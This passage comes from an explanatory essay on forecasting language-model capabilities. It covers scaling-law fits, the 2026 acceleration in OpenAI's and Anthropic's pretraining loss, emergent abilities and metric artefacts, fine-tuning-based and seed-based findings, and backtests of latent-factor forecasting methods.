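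The curves could in principle use extra information to detect a corpus that starts badly and improves quickly. But this requires estimating each corpus's slope, and with a few small models, errors in the slopes evidently reduced accuracy at least as much as the extra information improved it. The crude method also has an advantage in ranking corpora, because if its predictions are wrong by a similar amount for every large model, the ranking is still correct. This doesn't help someone who needs the actual score, so DataDecide is evidence about choosing recipes but provides little evidence about forecasting scores.

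Predictions did improve when the researchers measured the same variable, the small models' performance, with less noise. By replacing accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, they could predict the better corpus in over 80% of pairs on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute.

### OpenAI's loss record and the break of 2026

All these tests stay within one recipe or a few similar ones. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published much broader data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post reports the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models (models before any later training) since GPT-3.5, measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

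GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a 40% probability. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a 47% probability, and an unreleased model had 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

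Most of that fall happened in one year. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

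A standard scaling law implies the opposite. If compute grows by a fixed factor every year, then under L = L∞ + k/C^α the loss above the floor L∞ shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, so the yearly drop keeps getting smaller. For the drop to become 7.1 times as large, the logarithm of compute would have to grow more than 7.1 times as fast. A company that was doubling its compute each year would have to multiply it by more than 130 each year instead.

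Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two slopes is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the recent rate, or in about a year and a half at the old rate.

Several things weaken the record as a test of scaling laws. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the models departed from a compute law. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The figures may also be uncorrected for a change of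 tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope look too flat.

Another possible explanation is that the break mostly reflects one company's history. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it.

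Anthropic's figures give this reading some support. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss curve on December 4. By 机器之心's numbers, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then to an internal model of November 2026. This rough doubling probably overstates the recent speed-up, because the last model is unreleased and so its date includes no launch delay. According to Techkoll, METR also finds the speed-up less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributes part of the difference to how flat OpenAI's loss was before 2026. The companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Still, if compute grew steadily, a compute law would not predict a speed-up at both companies in the same year.

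### What compute leaves out

The most direct omission from these laws is improvement in efficiency. A law fitted to one series of training runs describes one training recipe, and developers keep finding recipes that reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds this improvement to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues by letting each parameter and each token count for more in later years. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times per year, a wide range that compounds in a forecast covering several years.

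With efficiency included, the law has two inputs, compute and date. It still would not have predicted the break of 2026. If compute and efficiency both grow at steady rates, their product does too, and the yearly drop in loss still shrinks. Forecasting the acceleration would have required knowing that one of the rates was about to change.

By 2026, efficiency gains had become large enough to outweigh differences in compute. 机器之心 cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each. That is less than three times the compute of Meta's 2024 flagship Llama 3 model. A curve fitted to Meta's ladder of models would predict only a modest gain from tripling compute.

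Loss reflects these efficiency gains, which makes it a better predictor than compute, but it misses whatever happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article show the size of the gap. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

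| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Any curve from loss to capability fitted to models from early 2024 would have greatly underestimated the reasoning models, even with precise predictions of their loss.

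In 2026 the relationship failed in the other direction. Techkoll reports that loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching change in trend. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that progress in this skill can change benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If they are right, a forecast that goes from compute to loss to capability needs at least one more variable to get from loss to capability, and a ladder of base models provides no data on that variable.

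Ivanov tried the simplest candidate for that variable, the release date, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used a linear regression to predict the capability index from loss and date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall.

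With 19 models and one input already in use, a second input has to explain about 6% of the remaining variance to be worth including. This effect is far enough from zero, relative to its interval, to explain well over that. However, the regression's R² of 0.90 is in-sample, and Ivanov did not test the equation on later models. The date is also a proxy for everything developers learned about reinforcement learning in those 18 months, so its effect depends on how fast they happened to learn it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models, or if developers had agreed to limit loss and put all their effort into the later stages of training.

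## Training experiments: abilities that appear abruptly

A forecaster can fit a curve from compute or loss to a benchmark score only if scores change as models grow. On some tasks, small models all score at chance, while somewhat larger ones do far better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By that definition, forecasters cannot predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

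One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in compute, until accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models jumped on the same test at about 10^23 FLOP, so compute alone did not determine where the jump came. (As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out, people also use "emergence" for abilities that nobody trained a model to have, and for internal models of the world. Here it means only the sharp rise with scale.)

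Wei and colleagues suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables, but extra inputs can't improve a forecast made before the jump. If ten small models all score 0%, a regression of their scores on compute, release date and the share of code in the training text gives every input a coefficient of zero, because the scores don't vary. Most proposed remedies therefore change what the forecaster measures.

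### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute many of the jumps to the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

If all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, per-token accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give scores of 11%, 35% and 60%. The score rises sharply even though per-token accuracy improves by smaller and smaller steps.

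They tested this on GPT-3 models with four-digit addition. Performance jumped when they scored answers by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. Small test sets had also hidden some early progress, since a test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate of one in a thousand. With more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had catalogued in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They explicitly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

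The usual reply is that the exact-match score is often the one people care about. A program with 95% of its tokens right may not run. A forecaster could extrapolate the per-token accuracy p and then convert it to p^L, the score for an answer of L tokens, but the conversion magnifies errors. With ten tokens, forecasting a p of 0.91 when the true value is 0.90 gives a score of 39% instead of 35%. With 100 tokens, forecasting 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 gives 37% instead of 13%. For long answers, the extrapolation of the smooth metric therefore has to be extremely accurate.

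### Multiple choice and the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes another difficulty with multiple-choice tests. With the same loss on the correct option, a model can answer correctly or incorrectly, depending on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If all 60% falls on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly.

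They measured how closely performance on each question tracked compute, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options and rescaled it to sum to 1, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, a smooth measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, did not restore them, although jumps had disappeared under that score in the 2023 paper.

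These fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark either. The average probability on wrong options is little help in predicting whether any one of them will be more probable than the correct option on a given question. A good forecast would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, which adds three quantities per question on a four-option test. These quantities are hard to predict. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the paper leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate these probabilities accurately.

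### Measuring very small pass rates

On tasks that aren't multiple choice, a forecaster can look for rare successes. OpenAI's HumanEval equation doesn't work for problems that small models never solve. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts to get the pass rate. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, it could measure pass rates near one in 100,000.

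They trained two series of models on different text, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and fitted

pass rate = exp(−c/N^α)

to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Here N is model size, and c and α are fitted parameters. They then predicted the pass rate of the largest model, first with one curve for the whole benchmark and then with a separate curve for each problem.

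| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, a task in which a model guesses a film from emojis.

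Fitting a separate curve to each problem adds two parameters per problem, yet it gave better forecasts in three of the four cases. This fits bias-variance theory, because problems differ in difficulty and in how fast models improve on them, and each problem has its own data. For problems with too few passes, the researchers also used an extra input, the models' loss on the correct answer, to help predict the pass rate.

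The test was less demanding than it sounds. Hu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the forecasts only required predicting small pass rates from even smaller ones, not a large jump. On five of eight other tasks, which tested whether models could follow unusual patterns in a prompt, pass rates rose faster than the equation allows. Hu and colleagues later fitted a more flexible curve to those results but did not use it to make a forecast.

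### Loss as the predictor

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues kept the ordinary scores but used pretraining loss instead of compute as the input. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks at many points during training. On each benchmark, models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score. Loss could therefore replace two inputs, model size and number of training tokens.

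Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

The researchers also tried smooth metrics on the two exams, but the probability of the correct answer still began to rise only near the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a jump on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, with a probability-based metric. The choice of metric therefore doesn't explain every jump.

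Models of different sizes jumped at a consistent loss, but tracking loss did not give earlier warning. Someone who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen four flat lines and had no reason to expect a change at 2.2. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can estimate when others trained on the same text will cross it. The threshold doesn't apply to models with different training text or a different tokenizer, because their losses aren't comparable.

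### Fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues did get earlier warning. They fine-tuned small models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task itself. Fine-tuned models leave chance level at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the jump further toward weak models. The researchers describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

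score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted all five parameters to fine-tuned small models, then reduced D, the number of examples, to the handful in an ordinary prompt to forecast when models will show the ability without fine-tuning.

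They fitted the equations to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They also left out the better-trained versions to measure how early the method would have predicted the jump. It would have done so at 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the jump on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

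An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. The researchers' conversion for Meta's Llama 2 equates a 0.15 drop in loss with an increase from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. The same error would matter less for the smaller models in the test, whose loss falls faster with size. The researchers also compared several forms of the equation on the same four benchmarks, which may make the chosen form look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

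That conversion comes from a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that models trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model is that large, so the forecast remains untested. Fine-tuning on one task may also be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

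### The same recipe with different results

All these forecasts assume that a training recipe leads to one result, but the result can depend on the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial parameters and usually the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that could add the longer numbers and models that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump where that share passed one half.

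They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, each with its final attention layer and output layer randomised differently, and trained them on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored 25% (chance) or more, while others scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format. Loss on the questions also fell into separate clusters, so the split was not just a product of right-or-wrong scoring. Pretraining loss showed no such split. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture consistently scored around chance or above.

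In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined full training runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

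This limits forecasts that give a single score. Suppose a run has a 60% chance of producing a model that scores 90% and a 40% chance of producing one that scores 0%. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 54%, a score that no run will produce, and its RMSE is 44 points. Knowing the compute, data and architecture exactly wouldn't reduce that error. A useful forecast would have to give the probability of success and the score if the run succeeds separately.

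In both studies, larger models succeeded more reliably, so the randomness may matter less for large models on abilities that smaller ones already have. It matters most near the size at which an ability first appears, which is where people most want a warning. Developers rarely train their largest model more than once, so they can't see how much of its result was due to luck.

### Warning signs during training

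Developers can still monitor an individual training run. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jumps in ability coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. When they copied attention patterns from the model just after a jump into the model just before it, the earlier model gained most of the new ability.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used such a change as an early warning. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds and tracked when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. They learned this between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A component that attends to the previous token always formed first, and the order in which models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps. Training loss predicted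 the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had already begun. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the jump fell within the predicted 300-step interval.

The experiments also compared forecasts from one signal and from several, using small networks that start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. A forecaster with many features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs of the same kind. Its warning time fell sharply when the training method changed, because the features that had prevented false alarms no longer behaved as before. A single measure of what the network had learned internally still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

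Adding a second signal did help when Howe chose it from knowledge of the mechanism. In an artificial language designed to make the rule fail, the attention component formed in ten runs where the ability could not develop, so the rule gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring early signs of copying as well eliminated these false alarms. This approach works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and Howe tested it only on very small models.

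### When a better measurement is worth more than another input

A better measurement helps most while ordinary scores are still at chance. Heavy sampling and fine-tuning both create variation that a forecaster can extrapolate where the usual test shows none. Once scores have begun to rise, a forecaster can use compute alone to predict the results of much larger training runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most HumanEval problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Forecasts based on fine-tuning extended to models with at most 4.3 times the compute, which is about a year's warning for a developer that quadruples its training compute every year.

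Another input helps when models score the same on the existing measure but have different prospects, as in Howe's misleading language. Latent factors are one candidate, and Ruan and colleagues used them to predict performance on emergent BIG-Bench tasks across public models. Forecasts for reasoning models also need an input besides pretraining loss. Because o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, no loss threshold could have predicted when their gains would arrive.

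## Comparisons across public models: compute against latent factors

Inside an AI company, researchers can train a ladder of models that differ only in scale. Forecasters outside have to work with public models, which come from many developers and many training recipes. The simplest way to use them is to ignore the recipes, estimate each model's training compute from its size and token count, and fit one curve from compute to score through all the models. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted curves of this kind to public models from different families. (A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.)

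Compute predicts capabilities poorly when models' training recipes differ. Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and scores 58% on MMLU. BLOOM used 17 times as much compute but scores 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so no curve that rises with compute can fit both models.

Ruan and colleagues measured how much error comes from ignoring training recipes by fitting compute curves to weaker public models and using them to predict the scores of stronger ones. On four single tasks, the root-mean-square error ranged from about 10 to 33 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the error in the average score was 8 points when models answered directly and 6 points when they first reasoned in writing. Averaging over many tasks probably cancels some of the noise, but in another test on the same collection, with newer models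 included, the compute curve was still off by 16 points.

### From benchmarks to factors to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a few capability numbers, S, which they extracted from each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Three equations define the method:

score on ordinary benchmark i ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ · log C + ν (with a different θ and ν for each family)

score on the target task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

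In the first equation, every benchmark score is a weighted sum of the same few capabilities. In the second, capabilities rise with the logarithm of compute, but each family converts compute into capability at its own rate. The third is a logistic curve with capabilities as the input instead of compute, so the forecaster can include models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret, in the fit. Its β and α are the same for every family, so models from all developers can help to estimate them.

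To check the first equation, they collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and several tests of common sense. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three components for about 97%. PC-1 is roughly a weighted average of the eight scores, PC-2 puts most weight on mathematics and code, and PC-3 mainly tracks programming. The number of factors is low partly because several of the chosen benchmarks test similar things.

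The second equation also fit PC-1 well. In each of the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, a straight line against log compute had an R² of at least 0.94, although several families have only three or four models, and a line easily fits so few points. The slopes differed a lot between families. Ten times the compute raised PC-1 by 0.52 in Llama 2 and by 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. PC-2 was less regular, falling with compute in Llama 2 and rising in Pythia. Compute within a family mostly moves the first factor, while the other two depend more on the family's training recipe.

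### Llama-2-equivalent FLOP

A weighted sum of principal components is hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into familiar units. They fit a straight line from log compute to the sum P = β · S + α, using only the Llama 2 models:

P = w · log C + b

For any other model, they then solve for the compute at which the Llama 2 line would reach the same P:

log(Llama-2-equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

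The result is the compute that Meta would have needed, with the Llama 2 recipe, to match that model on the target task. The published weights for two-digit multiplication give Phi-2 an equivalent of about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 12 times what Microsoft used to train it. BLOOM's equivalent is about 4.9 × 10^22, an eighth of its real compute. (Phi-2's advantage is somewhat inflated, because the count leaves out the compute spent on generating its synthetic training text.)

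This conversion relabels the horizontal axis and adds no information. A model's position on the charts comes from its benchmark scores, although the charts look like compute scaling laws. The same model can have a different compute equivalent for each task. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues revised the paper to stress that the predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training compute.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

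The default test separates the 47 weaker models from the 30 stronger ones at the compute of Llama 2 7B. The researchers extracted the components from the weaker models only, so the stronger ones could not influence the factors.

Four of the targets were BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classified as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the 47 models already scored close to 100% on the arithmetic tasks, which made the forecast trivial, so Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the inputs. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps proved to be steep but continuous S-curves, and scores from models barely above chance were often enough to predict where performance would rise.

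They also forecast how much models gain from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this they fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain of thought. For a Llama 2 model, the two curves give these scores:

| Training compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2% | 3% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7% | 19% |
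| 10^24 FLOP | 18% | 64% |

Tests on small models alone would have suggested that the technique hardly works. A third curve covered self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. At 10^24 FLOP, self-consistency adds about five points to the chain-of-thought score.

The last two targets were AgentBench and AgentBoard, both collections of multi-step tasks. Here the researchers held out the top 10% of models: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The three-factor forecasts missed by 1.5 and 6 points, respectively. Those are good results, but a test on one or two models is weak evidence. The AgentBench error also depends on the split. When the researchers held out the top 20% instead, it rose to 7.6 points and the forecasts were too low.

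The table gives the RMSE on held-out models in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors in the paper's appendix. Compute figures are missing for the agent benchmarks because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published theirs.

| Target | Compute | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 16 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Persian questions | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
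| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 17 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 16 |
| AgentBench | – | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| AgentBoard | – | 14 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 13 |

On all seven targets with a compute figure, three factors cut the error to between a third and a half of what compute gave.

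### An advantage of information

A developer knows a model's compute before training starts, but the factors come from seven or eight benchmark scores of the finished model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that forecasters should replace compute with factors.

For a future model, a small mistake in guessing the factors is expensive. The fitted curve for word unscrambling is

score = σ(2.00 · log10 C̄ − 6.11)

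where C̄ is Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. If a model's true score is 50% and the forecaster's guess for C̄ is too high by a factor of two, the forecast comes out at 65%. That 15-point miss is already larger than the compute curve's typical error of 11 points, and a factor of two is a small error next to the gaps between real and equivalent compute for Phi-2 and BLOOM. Later backtests have tried forecasting PC-1 itself from dates or compute, which is the fair version of the contest.

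Some of compute's disadvantage also comes from mixing families. Ruan and colleagues fitted compute curves to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models alone and predicted the larger members of the family. The error was 1.8 points on word unscrambling and 6.6 on the Persian questions, compared with 11 and 9.7 for the curve across all families. They say this approach needs at least five models from a single family, and even then it worked well on only one of the two tasks. Few developers release that many sizes, but a forecaster who has such a family may need only compute to predict its next member.

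The factor method is still useful for existing models, because researchers can use it to compare a new prompting technique across dozens of them without training any.

### What happens when factors are added

The versions with one, two, three and four factors all use the same benchmark scores from the same models, so none has more information than the others. This makes comparing them the cleanest evidence in the paper on whether more variables help.

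Going from one factor to three lowered the error on every target, often by more than half. Adding the fourth raised it on every target. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the error on the fitted models and the error on the held-out ones moved like this:

| Factors | RMSE on fitted models | RMSE on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 14 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 17 |

Choosing the number of factors by fit alone would have selected four and more than doubled the forecast error. This is probably because the first three components already account for about 97% of the variance, so the weaker models vary too little along the fourth to estimate its coefficient reliably.

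One factor was too few for a different reason. Models of similar general ability evidently differ in how good they are at arithmetic, and a single number for general ability can't capture that difference. On word unscrambling and subtraction, PC-1 alone forecast worse than compute did, even though it combined eight measured scores for the first task and seven for the second. The subtraction forecast was useless with one or two factors, missing by 60 points each time, but missed by only 13 with three.

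The three-factor subtraction curve shows that a regression can forecast tolerably with weights that make no causal sense. When the factors are translated back to benchmarks, the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what a pronoun refers to. The benchmark scores are collinear, so the forecast holds as long as future models keep the same correlations. It would fail for a model trained specifically on pronouns in many languages.

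Ruan and colleagues chose three factors partly because three gave the best held-out results in most experiments. The figures for three are therefore somewhat flattering, since the researchers used the same held-out models to help choose the method and then to judge it. As a check, they varied the cutoff between weaker and stronger models so that the held-out share ran from 60% down to 5%, and summed the squared error over that range. They did this for each of the four emergent tasks, setting the cutoff once by compute and once by score. They report that the factors gave much lower error than compute in seven of the eight cases, but one of the seven, word unscrambling with models divided by score, is nearly a tie (0.0116 against 0.0118).

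The exception was the Persian questions when models were split by compute, where the three-factor error was twice that of compute and more than six times that of PC-1 alone. On the three GSM8K targets, two factors did slightly better than three over the full range of splits. So the best number of factors depends on the task and the amount of data, and the preference for three is more a finding about these 77 models than a general rule.

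### How many models the fit needs

The paper also varied the number of models while keeping three factors. To choose a small set, the researchers picked whole families whose capabilities were as spread out as possible, using a formula from experimental design that minimises expected prediction error. With 4, 8, 12 and 20 models chosen this way, the error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 18, 16, 11 and 9 points, compared with 7 for all 47.

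Fitted to four models, the curve had more parameters than data points. It passed through all four almost exactly but missed the held-out models by 18 points.

The variety of models mattered more than how many there were. Twenty models drawn at random gave an error of 40 points, far worse than four well-chosen ones. This was a single draw, and another might have gone better, but the result fits the theory that an input helps only if it varies in the data. A forecaster with a limited evaluation budget should spend it on models that differ from each other, including ones that specialise in code, rather than on more of the usual kind.

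### Predictions published in advance

Ruan and colleagues tested the formulas they had published in May 2024, without refitting them, on 20 newer models from eight families, all released by that September. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far more compute than any model used to fit the formulas.

The updated charts, which include these models, give the following errors. The earlier figures are the ones from before the update.

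| Target | Compute, updated | 3 factors, earlier | 3 factors, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 11 | 9.9 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 9.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 21 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 21 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Accuracy fell on five targets and rose slightly on the two arithmetic ones. The largest drop was on GSM8K with direct answers, where the error nearly doubled, and Ruan and colleagues concede that this forecast was "a bit off". The updated figures appear to pool old and new models. If so, the error on the new models alone was higher, perhaps 7 points on direct-answer GSM8K. The three-factor curves still predicted every target much better than compute did, and a method that had only fitted noise would have done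 much worse.

Publishing the formulas in advance ruled out refitting, but the researchers still had to wait for each new model and measure its ordinary benchmark scores before they could predict its performance on the target tasks. The test shows that the relation between those scores and performance on the target tasks held steady for four months. It doesn't show whether the formulas could have predicted how good a model such as Llama 3.1 would be before its release.

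They also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks that a public leaderboard had just adopted. Forecasts from three factors were off by 2.9 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 4.7 on the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and 3.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. Forecasts from compute were off by 4.8, 11 and 16 points, respectively. The researchers had left out benchmarks on which no open model did much better than chance, so this test, too, used tasks where forecasting was feasible.

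### Measurement error and reasoning models

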